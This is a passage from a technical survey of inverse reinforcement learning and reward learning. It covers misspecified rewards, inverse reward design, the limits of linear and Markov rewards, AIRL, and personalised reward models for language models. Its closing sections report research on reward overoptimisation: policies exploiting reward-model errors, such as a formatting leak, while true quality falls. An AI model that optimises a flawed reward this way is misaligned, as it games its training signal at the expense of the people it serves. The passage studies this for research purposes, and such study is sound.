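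Another proposal treats apparent mistakes as the best use of limited thinking time in the environments where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would be extremely hard to carry out and assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate asked the narrower question of how far a demonstrator can depart from the observer's model before the inferred reward goes wrong. Some errors are harmless. Suppose the observer assumes, like Ramachandran and Amir, that action probabilities are proportional to exp(αQ*). If the demonstrator's most likely action in each state is optimal, the inferred reward has the same optimal actions as the true one, however wrong the assumed probabilities are. A wrong α changes only the scale of the reward.

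A wrong discount factor is more dangerous. Suppose a driver can stop now at a kiosk worth 1 or drive on for two steps to a restaurant worth 3. With γ = 0.5, the restaurant is worth 0.75 now, so a soft-optimal driver stops at the kiosk 56% of the time. An observer who knows the kiosk's worth but assumes γ = 0.9 concludes that the restaurant is worth 0.93. The observer would then send the driver to the kiosk even if both were next door, mistaking impatience for a preference for the kiosk. Skalse and Abate proved that, under the standard models, any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to a reward with the wrong optimal policy. In a 2024 paper, they found that even very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

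More varied data would correct this mistake. When the restaurant is only one step away, the same driver stops at the kiosk 38% of the time. The two percentages imply a discount factor of 0.5 and a restaurant worth 3. This calculation still assumes that each step of delay reduces value by the same proportion, which is not true of people who discount hyperbolically, for whom the first step reduces it most.

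## What a linear reward cannot express

An observer can also be wrong about the form of the reward. Most of the methods described so far assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Brown and Niekum give the standard defence of this assumption, which is that linear weights do not limit which rewards the model can represent, because the features can be non-linear. In a finite problem, the designer could even use one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Any reward that depends only on the state is then a weighted sum of these features, with each state's reward as its weight.

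The defence is right in principle, but one feature per state brings back the long table that designers use features to avoid. In practice the designer picks a short list of features in advance. The driver may care about a trade-off that no weighted sum of those features describes, or about something missing from the list. Some goals also depend on more than the current state and action, so no features of these can express them.

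### Trade-offs that no weights describe

Suppose roadworks reduce the totals of route C from (3, 3) to (1.5, 1.5), while A and B stay at (4, 0) and (0, 4). The driver judges each trip by the worse of its two totals, and so still takes C, which scores 1.5 while the others score 0. An observer who assumes a linear reward needs weights for which

```
C is at least as good as A:   1.5·(w_speed + w_safety) ≥ 4·w_speed
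C is at least as good as B:   1.5·(w_speed + w_safety) ≥ 4·w_safety
```

Adding the two lines gives three times the sum of the weights on the left and four times the sum on the right, so the sum cannot be positive. In every solution except (0, 0), both weights are negative. Ng and Russell's margin method, with weights limited to between −1 and 1, returns (−1, −1), so the observer concludes that the driver dislikes both speed and safety.

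| Route | (Speed, safety) | Worse total | Value at inferred weights (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 0 | −4 |
| B | (0, 4) | 0 | −4 |
| C during the roadworks | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | −3 |
| C after the roadworks | (3, 3) | 3 | −6 |

When the roadworks end, C ranks last under the inferred weights, although the driver likes it even more than before. Maximum-entropy inference, which allows for mistakes, has the same problem. If the driver takes C on 90% of days and A and B on 5% each, it fits a weight of −2.89 to both features.

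Now suppose the driver can also stay at home, with totals of (0, 0). If C is at least as good as staying at home, the sum of the weights must be at least 0. It also cannot be positive, so it must be 0. Route C is then worth 0, and A and B must not be worth more than C, so only the zero reward is left.

Both results follow because the best option is the one furthest in the direction set by the weights. Without the option of staying at home, C is a corner of the triangle ABC, but it lies on the side facing the origin, so it is the best option only when both weights are negative. With the option of staying at home, the triangle is larger, with corners at A, B and the origin. C is now inside the triangle, and an interior point is never the furthest in any direction.

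A coin toss between A and B gives (2, 2) on average, more of both features than C. Syed and Schapire's apprentice, which assumes that both weights are non-negative and sum to 1, would therefore choose the coin toss and count it as an improvement of 0.5 over C. The driver would object, because the worse total is 0 whichever route the coin picks. Matching feature totals doesn't protect the driver either. An apprentice that takes A three days in eight, B three days in eight and stays home the other two matches C's totals exactly, but its worse total is 0 every day. The bound for nearly linear rewards doesn't help here, because even the best linear approximation is off by 0.86 on some option, so the bound allows a loss greater than C's entire value.

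For a single choice of route, a third feature equal to the worse of the speed and safety totals would solve the problem. On a trip with many steps, however, the worse total depends on everything that has happened so far. The state would have to include both running totals, which would greatly increase the number of states.

### Features missing from the reward

A designer can also leave something important out of the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She considers only these kinds of ground, so her reward does not penalise lava, and when the robot later encounters some, it drives straight through.

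Their solution is to treat the reward that Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants, not as its definition. They assume that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour on the maps she had in mind:

```
P(written weights | true weights w)   is proportional to   exp( β w·φ̃ )
```

Here φ̃ lists the expected feature totals of a robot that follows the written reward on those maps, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The lava entry of φ̃ is 0 whatever reward Alice writes, because the training maps contain no lava. The true lava weight therefore has no effect on the formula, so the robot learns nothing about it.

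To invert the formula exactly, the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written. One approximation uses a random sample of these rewards. In another, the robot runs maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as if it had seen β demonstrations with feature totals φ̃.

The robot must then plan cautiously. Suppose a shortcut across one lava square saves 2 units, and the robot considers lava weights of −10 and +10 equally likely. The average weight is 0, so a robot that plans with the average reward takes the shortcut. In the worst case the shortcut loses 8 units, so a cautious robot goes around the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold.

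The worst case over several sets of weights is not a linear reward, for the same reason that the driver's worse total is not. It cannot be split into one reward per state, so ordinary planning methods do not work, but the linear programme of Syed, Bowling and Schapire does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by taking the worst weights separately at each step. Their sample then had to include, for each type of ground, a set of weights that gave that type a low reward, rather than a single set that gave all of them low rewards.

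"Inverse Reward Design" tested its cautious robot on grid maps with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test, and counted the runs that touched lava. When the robot had a feature for each type of ground, including lava, it reliably avoided lava, touching it in far fewer runs than a robot that took the written reward literally. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings on all the training maps, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

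In two harder versions, no feature marked lava, and the robot received 50 raw measurements whose distribution depended on the type of ground. The method still worked well when the written reward was a linear function of these measurements, because some of the weights consistent with Alice's intentions penalised lava's unusual readings. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

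The method can therefore show which weights the training maps did not determine, but only if the features register the danger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the features were the ground's red, green and blue colour values, probably no linear reward would closely approximate the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the linear form but allows for features learned from data.

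### Optimising part of what people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study how much harm an incomplete reward can do. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but a robot maximises a reward that depends on only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs between attributes. They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it further to increase an attribute that its reward includes. Similarly, a navigation system that counts only speed sends the driver along A, where safety is 0.

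Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. They reward the system only for revenue and quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the system shifts resources evenly toward revenue and quality, the total rises to 20, when all four quantities equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and quality reach 7.07 each and the other two reach 0. The reward rises the whole time, even while the total is falling.

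Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be unlimited when at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough and every extreme change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a typical cause, because each further gain in a rewarded attribute is worth less or takes more resources. They say the website meets these conditions, but their formula does not quite fit. It squares well-being, so a negative value uses as many resources as the same positive value, and the system has no reason to push well-being below 0.

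One remedy is to make the robot keep the omitted attributes constant, so that every gain in its reward is a real gain, but this is hard for attributes that nobody has listed. Another is to revise the reward regularly, each time rewarding the attributes that currently give the most value per unit of resources. Small steps then improve the world, provided the robot does not waste resources. In the website example, the designers would start by rewarding revenue and quality and stop when all four quantities reached 5.

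A reward can also include every attribute but trade them off wrongly. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objected that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only rewards that omit attributes. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, therefore studied agents that want more of every attribute, as people do, but may trade them off differently. Such an agent seeks an outcome on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where one attribute can rise only if another falls. Cross and colleagues prove that for every outcome on the frontier, however bad for people, some such agent prefers it to all the others.

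In Cross and colleagues' example, an agent that runs a restaurant cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The same can happen to the driver with weights (1, 0.4) on the original three routes. A navigation system that puts more than three-quarters of the weight on safety chooses B, which is worth 1.6 to this driver, even though C is worth 4.2. Cross and colleagues prove that such agents exist, but don't establish how likely training is to produce one.

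### Goals that depend on the past

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues found tasks that no such reward can express. In one, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, but any direction will do. In another, there are two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state.

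A driver faces the second kind of task with a motorway pass that is valid for one of the two legs of a trip, and that the driver wants to use. The acceptable plans are to take the motorway first and then the side road, or the reverse. Suppose both roads on the first leg lead to the same second junction. For any rewards on the four stretches of road,

```
value(motorway, side road) + value(side road, motorway)
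    =  value(motorway, motorway) + value(side road, side road)
```

because each side contains the same four rewards, with the same discounting. The two acceptable plans therefore cannot both beat the two unacceptable ones, whatever features describe the junctions and turns. The problem disappears if the state also records whether the driver has used the pass.

Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It uses a linear programme to look for a reward under which all acceptable policies are equally good and beat every unacceptable policy that differs from one of them in a single action. They ran it on random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In almost every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share of such tasks was larger when the acceptable policies were very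 different from one another. A task can also have a suitable reward in each environment but no single reward that works in all of them.

Skalse and Abate's *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markovian reward to express multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks. Modal tasks concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

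### Goals about averages

Recording more history in the state does not help a driver who cares about averages over many trips. Suppose the driver wants to maximise the lower of average speed and average safety, and C is still at (1.5, 1.5). The best policy is to toss a coin between A and B each day, which gives an average of 2 on both. But any fixed reward that makes this coin toss optimal also makes it optimal to take A every day or B every day, and this driver values both of those policies at 0.

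The worse of two averages is a concave function of how often the driver takes each route, so a mixture of two policies scores at least the average of their separate scores. Lin and colleagues studied the problem of maximising a concave function of visit frequencies. This problem includes maximising ordinary rewards, exploring as evenly as possible, matching an expert's visit frequencies and penalising visits to unsafe states.

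Their algorithm uses a reward that changes with the policy. In each round, it estimates how often the current policy visits each state–action pair, sets the pair's reward to the rate at which the objective increases with that frequency, and takes a natural-gradient step using these rewards.

Suppose an expert takes actions A and B half the time each, while the apprentice takes A, B and C 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. If the objective is minus the sum of the squared differences between their frequencies, the temporary rewards are −0.4 for A, 0.6 for B and −0.2 for C. The apprentice shifts towards B, but B's reward becomes negative if the apprentice takes it more than half the time.

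When the algorithm collects new data in every round, the number of trials needed to guarantee an error of ε grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as many trials. With the faster rate for reused data, halving the error takes about four times as many. The theorems require a smooth objective, so they do not directly cover the worse of two averages, which has a kink where the averages are equal.

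### Whether one number is enough

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) describe a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories. They prove that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent these preferences if and only if five axioms hold. The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. The proof also has a version for the proof checker Lean.

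- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Temporal indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

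The motorway pass violates the last axiom because it reverses the driver's preference, and a factor from 0 to 1 can only weaken a preference or leave it unchanged. The driver prefers the side road on the second leg after taking the motorway on the first, but prefers the motorway after taking the side road.

The driver who cares about averages violates independence. For this driver, taking A every day and taking B every day are equally good, so under independence they should remain equally good when each is mixed equally with B. But mixing A with B gives the coin toss, which scores 2, while mixing B with B is still B every day, which scores 0.

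Bowling and colleagues show that limits on averages can violate independence too. Suppose a driver wants the highest average speed with an average safety of at least 1.5. The driver prefers route C to A because only C meets the limit. An equal mixture of A and B has an average speed of 2 and an average safety of 2, while an equal mixture of C and B has a speed of 0.75 and a safety of 2.75. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the driver now prefers the faster one, which contains A.

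The case for a single reward is that the axioms are reasonable requirements for a goal. Bowling and colleagues argue that someone who prefers an apple to a banana should still prefer the apple when a coin toss decides whether they get the fruit or some chocolate. They also point out that adding information to the state can remove some of the counterexamples, as it does for the motorway pass. They regard psychologists' evidence that people violate the axioms as evidence about how people behave, not about the goals they pursue.

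Critics object that the axioms exclude some goals that people have. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the hypothesis means rejecting goals whose values are incomparable or have no common scale. Bowling and colleagues recognise that liking apples and bananas equally is different from having no preference between justice and mercy. Limits on averages are also hard to dismiss as irrational, since a regulator might sensibly limit the average emissions of a fleet of cars.

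Separating goals from behaviour also does not help an observer infer a reward, because the observer sees only behaviour. If a driver's choices violate the axioms, a reward fitted to those choices can misrepresent the driver's goals, even if the goals satisfy every axiom.

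## From hand-written to learned features, 2010 to 2026

Most of the methods described so far depend on somebody choosing good features. Around 2010, researchers began to learn the features from demonstrations as well, first by combining simple measurements and later with neural networks.

### Features built from simpler ones

A reward that is linear in sensible features can still leave out how they interact. Suppose the reward for speeding is 1 higher than for going slowly on an open road, but 1 lower near a police car. An observer has one feature for speeding and another for a nearby police car. The police car is there whichever speed the driver picks, so its weight cancels out of the comparison, and speeding gets the same weight in both places. A soft-optimal driver speeds 73% of the time on the open road and 27% near police. If the observer sees both situations equally often, the average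 is 50%, and maximum-entropy inference gives speeding a weight of 0. Adding a third feature, equal to 1 when the driver speeds near police, lets the observer represent both preferences, with weights of 1 on speeding and −2 on the new feature.

In 2010 Sergey Levine, Zoran Popović and Vladlen Koltun published an algorithm that builds such combinations automatically. Levine, Koltun and Popović, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, then modelled the reward as a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs. Their method stores the measurements xᵢ of some states, usually ones from the demonstrations, and learns a reward for each. The reward anywhere else is

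```
reward(x)         = Σ αᵢ × similarity(x, xᵢ)
similarity(x, x′) = β exp( −½ Σ λₖ (xₖ − x′ₖ)² )
```

This is still a weighted sum, but its features are similarities to the stored points. The method also learns the numbers λₖ, which control how much each measurement matters, so it can ignore an irrelevant measurement by setting its λ to zero. The method looks for a reward that is simple and makes the demonstrations likely under the maximum-entropy model. The zero reward is a problem here too, because the score for simplicity grows without limit if all the rewards shrink to zero and two stored points become indistinguishable. Levine and colleagues prevent this by treating the points' positions as slightly uncertain and adding a further penalty.

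They tested the method on a simulated highway where the driver should go fast but slow down near police. The Gaussian process penalised speeding near police, while linear maximum-entropy inference and the 2010 algorithm did not capture this relationship accurately. On grids with coloured objects, adding irrelevant colours harmed the Gaussian process less than it harmed the other two methods.

*Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) compared linear and nonlinear rewards within a single algorithm. The true reward for a simulated robot arm had a peak in the centre and four pits around it. Given only the coordinates of the arm's tip, the nonlinear version learned the reward but the linear version failed, because a linear function of two coordinates rises steadily in one direction and cannot have a peak in the middle. In a navigation task with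 a similar reward, 25 bell-shaped features spread over the area could express the reward well, and with these features the linear version needed fewer examples than the nonlinear one.

### Neural-network rewards

A Gaussian process still needs useful measurements to compare. In 2015 Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues proposed maximum entropy deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network with parameters θ computes the reward. The gradient has the same form as before:

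```
gradient  =  demonstrators' average of Σ ∇r(s,a)  −  model's average of Σ ∇r(s,a)
```

For a linear reward, ∇r is the feature vector φ, so this is the familiar difference in feature totals. For a neural network, ∇r changes during training, as if the features kept changing.

The second average requires the soft-optimal policy for each new reward. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Fu, Luo and Levine note that Wulfmeier's group tested only problems small enough to solve by value iteration. In 2016, Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced guided cost learning, which trains a policy alongside the reward instead of solving for the soft-optimal policy exactly. It samples trajectories from the trained policy and reweights them to correct for the difference between the two policies, so it can handle large problems with unknown dynamics.

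Finn and colleagues also showed that the same calculation can be done by training a policy network against a discriminator network, which tries to tell the expert's trajectories from the policy's. Fu and colleagues found that judging whole trajectories made learning too noisy. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), judges one step at a time. On a simulated four-legged "ant", the whole-trajectory version scored 461, AIRL scored 1,239, and the expert scored 1,538.

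### How AIRL separates reward from shaping

AIRL's discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the expert:

```
D = exp f / ( exp f + π(a|s) ),      f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)
```

Here π is the current policy, g is the reward that AIRL is meant to recover, and h is a shaping potential. AIRL alternates between training the discriminator and improving the policy. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π, or the reward f plus an entropy bonus. If training succeeds, the policy matches the expert's and D is ½ everywhere, so f equals log π, which is the expert's soft advantage.

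The junction where action a leads to road X and action b leads to road Y shows how the split works. The true reward is 2 on X and 0 elsewhere, γ is 0.9, and log π is −0.15 for a and −1.95 for b. On each road the driver has only one action, so log π is 0 there. Subtracting the equations for Y from those for X gives

```
at the junction:   0.9 × ( h(X) − h(Y) ) = 1.8                      so  h(X) − h(Y) = 2
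on the roads:      ( g(X) − h(X) ) − ( g(Y) − h(Y) ) = 0            so  g(X) − g(Y) = 2
```

AIRL therefore correctly recovers a reward that is 2 higher on X than on Y. The separation works only if g is restricted to states, because otherwise g = log π and h = 0 would fit just as well. As in the earlier discussion of shaping, the true reward must also depend only on the state, transitions must be deterministic and the states must be linked. Fu and colleagues prove that a reward can be right under all possible dynamics only if it depends on the state alone.

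In their hardest test, Fu, Luo and Levine learned a reward from a simulated four-legged ant running forwards. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The damaged ant had to turn its body and crawl with its hind legs.

| Method | Score on the damaged ant |
|---|---|
| Policy copied from the undamaged ant | −58.8 |
| Reward from the whole-trajectory method, states only | −43.4 |
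| Reward from AIRL, states only | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

AIRL's reward was the only learned one that made the ant move forward, but the ant scored only 41% of what it did with the true reward. Restricting the reward to states also hurts performance when nothing changes. On half-cheetah, another running task, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on actions and 892 with one that could not. The true reward in such tasks usually includes a penalty for effort, which a state-only reward cannot represent.

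### What a network gives up

With a linear reward and deterministic outcomes, maximum-entropy inference is a convex problem. Replacing the linear reward with even a very small network makes the problem non-convex. Suppose the reward is u × v × speed, with parameters u and v, and the true weight on speed is 1. Then u = v = 1 and u = v = −1 both fit perfectly, but the point halfway between them, u = v = 0, gives zero reward and fits worse. In a convex problem, the point halfway between two best solutions must also be a best solution.

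In the same example, infinitely many pairs of u and v give the same reward, so the reward no longer determines the parameters. The parameters are also hard to interpret. Abbeel and Ng could see a negative weight on collisions for the careful drivers, but no single parameter in a large network has such a clear meaning.

### Linear rewards for language models

The linear form returned in the reward models that developers use to train language models. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. A typical reward model is a language model with a linear final layer. The earlier layers turn the prompt x and response y into a vector φ(x,y), and the final layer computes the reward w·φ(x,y). In the Skywork reward model that several of the studies below use, the vector has 4,096 entries.

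The standard model of the comparisons, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, is soft-optimal choice between two options. If Δ is the preferred response's features minus the other response's, then

```
P(preference)   = σ(w·Δ),      σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)
log-likelihood  = Σ log σ(w·Δ)
information     = Σ σ(w·Δ) ( 1 − σ(w·Δ) ) Δ Δᵀ
```

If the features are fixed, the log-likelihood is concave in w, so fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression. The last line is the Fisher information matrix for the comparisons. A comparison gives information about the weights only in the direction of Δ, and gives little if almost everyone would answer it the same way. A feature that is equal for both responses, such as the difficulty of the question, cancels out.

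Theories of learning from preferences therefore need varied comparisons. Suppose an observer asks the driver to compare only route A, with totals of (4, 0), and route B, with totals of (0, 4). However many times the driver answers, the observer learns only the difference between the weights, which is 0.6 for the driver with weights (1, 0.4). Weights of (0.6, 0) and (2, 1.4) fit the answers equally well, but they rank A differently against a route C with totals of (3, 3). The first weights rank A above C, and the second rank C above A. Asking the driver to compare C with A as well would show which ranking is correct.

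Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao studied this problem in 2023 for a reward that is linear in known features. They proved that maximum likelihood recovers the reward as data accumulate, but that a policy trained on the fitted reward can still fail. A pessimistic version, which lowers uncertain reward estimates, does better if the comparisons cover the responses a good policy would give. In a real reward model the features are also learned, so treating them as known is at best an approximation.

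### Personal weights over shared features

A single reward also cannot represent disagreement between people. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that if 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, always giving the more popular answer disappoints the same 49%. They instead give each user u separate weights over shared features, so the reward is w_u·φ(x,y). Developers first learn the features and the raters' weights together, which is a non-convex problem. They then freeze the features and fit a new user's weights by logistic regression. Successor features and similar methods can also use those weights to find a policy for the new user.

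Two other groups proposed the same structure in spring 2025. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues use the information matrix to choose questions in the directions where a user's weights are most uncertain. Fifteen such questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. In *LoRe* (2025), Bose, Xiong and colleagues require each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (November 2026), Eldagla, Rane and colleagues tested whether personal weights help predict real people's choices.

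| Study | People | Comparisons per new person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues | 500 synthetic users | 10 | About 70% of preferences predicted |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 28 volunteers | 15 | Personalised response preferred 67% of the time |
| Bose and colleagues | 643 real users | About 4 | 71% predicted, against 61% with one reward for everyone (a data error affected these figures) |
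| Eldagla and colleagues | 60 real users | 5 to 50 | No improvement over shared weights |

Barreto and colleagues created synthetic users by randomly assigning each one a like or dislike for each of 13 features, such as the length of a response. Their model was not given these features and had to learn its own. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model did not help, which suggests that features trained on pooled opinions miss what people disagree about. They also proved that collecting more comparisons from the same raters cannot remove all the error. For a fixed number of comparisons, their error bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a different rater.

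Shenfeld and colleagues tested real people, but they learned the features from language models simulating users. The 95% confidence interval for their 67% result is 57% to 77%. They compared the tailored responses with GPT-4o's default responses, not with responses tailored to other people, so part of the gain may come from changes that most volunteers liked.

Eldagla and colleagues found that the code released with *LoRe* stored preferred responses as plain text but rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could spot the rejected response by its formatting. Fixing this reduced accuracy on new comparisons from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. Eldagla and colleagues report that the *LoRe* team confirmed in private correspondence that the error had affected its published figures.

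Eldagla and colleagues then divided each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part. On Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries, the shared part correctly predicted 3 percentage points more of the comparisons than the original reward model did. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, even though the 200 users had a median of 225 comparisons each. For new users with only five comparisons, personal weights reduced accuracy by 1.2 points. The personal part also made no reliable difference on PRISM, the dataset used for *LoRe*'s 71% result.

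The method finds personal preferences when they are strong enough. On artificial users with opposing tastes, each user's own weights predicted 91% of choices, while a single shared set predicted 52%. The method could still have missed weaker preferences in the real data, or preferences that the reward model's features do not express.

This test also showed a drawback of requiring non-negative weights that sum to 1. With a single feature, every user's weight must be 1, so one user cannot like what another dislikes. *LoRe*'s method predicted 51% of the artificial users' choices with one feature, while the version with signed weights predicted 89%. With a second feature, which can act as the negative of the first, *LoRe*'s method caught up.

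Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, explains when users' comparisons are enough to learn the shared features. The users' weights must span every direction in which a change to the features could alter the best response. If every user gave speed and safety equal weight, the system could learn only the sum of the two from their choices, and it could not serve a new user who wanted only speed. A simple learner's total loss stays bounded over time if the condition holds, but otherwise the total loss of any learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically.

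### Weights on named criteria

Learned features can be mixed together, and their weights adjusted to match, without changing any predictions, so the weights have no fixed meaning. *FaST* (2025) avoids this by first identifying features of responses and using a separate, frozen reward model to score each one. For each user, it learns only the weights on these scores, which it fits with McFadden's choice model.

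*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) infers a probability distribution over the weights on several rewards. For story writing, the inferred weights favoured expressive prose for a "Literary" persona and clear, coherent storytelling for a "Librarian". For summaries, policies trained with a persona's own weights beat those trained with equal weights or another persona's weights. The study of 28 volunteers lacked this last comparison as a control, although *The Missing Coefficients* used personas instead of volunteers.

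The names given to feature directions can also mislead. Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models the same instructions to write pairs of texts that differed in one quality, such as fluency, and used each model's pairs to locate that quality as a direction in a reward model's features. The two directions for each quality had an average cosine of 0.67, where 1 would mean they were identical. For repetition the cosine was −0.25, so the two directions were nearly unrelated and slightly opposed. A finding that a reward model favors repetition can therefore depend on which language model wrote the examples.

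### Inferring rewards from written answers

Developers also train language models on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, this is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which each token (a word or part of a word) is an action and the state is the text so far. The paper recovers a reward for each token from the trained model's probabilities, measures it relative to a baseline, and uses it for further reinforcement learning.

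As with the driver, log π fits the example answers perfectly, so a good fit does not show the method has found the writer's goals. Changing dynamics are less of a risk here than in driving, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. The inferred reward may still be wrong for new prompts or for answers unlike the examples.

### When a policy optimises the learned reward

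A reward model's features are learned from existing responses. A policy trained on the reward is then optimised to produce responses that score highly, including some that may do so only because the reward model overrates them. In an extreme case, the formatting error in *LoRe*'s code meant that a reward model could predict 98% of preferences by recognising brackets, but a policy trained on it would learn little about good writing. Testing on new comparisons did not reveal the problem because they contained the same error.

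Some rewards built on learned features remain useful when optimised. Barreto and colleagues used their personalised reward to choose among up to 40 responses from language models that had not supplied the training data. Its choices beat those of an ordinary reward model, and the advantage grew with the number of candidates. But choosing among 40 existing responses applies much less optimisation than training a policy, and each synthetic user's true preferences were a simple function of 13 features. AIRL's reward was used to train a new policy in a damaged body, and that policy learned to perform the task but scored less than half as much as one trained on the true reward.

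In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges and optimised policies to score well on smaller models trained to imitate it. With enough optimisation, the smaller models' scores kept rising while the large model's scores began to fall.

Accuracy on comparisons is also a poor predictor of how useful a reward model will be in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models' ranking accuracy with the true reward that language models gained from training on them. Even when the accuracy measure accounted for how harmful each error was, the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a reward model with 1.8 billion parameters scored 0.219 on downstream tasks, while a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 0.179.

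Personal information does not always improve the choice of response either. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) gave a language model a description of the user and had it choose among 64 candidate responses. Its choices were almost random, capturing only 1% to 2% of the possible improvement, and were no better than those of a judge without the description. The paper's own ranker, which uses a profile of the user's past content and no labelled comparisons, performed as well as the strongest method tested that factorises rewards by user.

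Fresh comparisons can correct some of these errors. In the online setting that Kang analyses, users keep choosing among responses from the current policy, so the data change with the policy. Pessimism, as in the work of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, helps when the weights are uncertain. Neither method helps if a good and a bad response have the same features, because both then get the same reward whatever the weights are.
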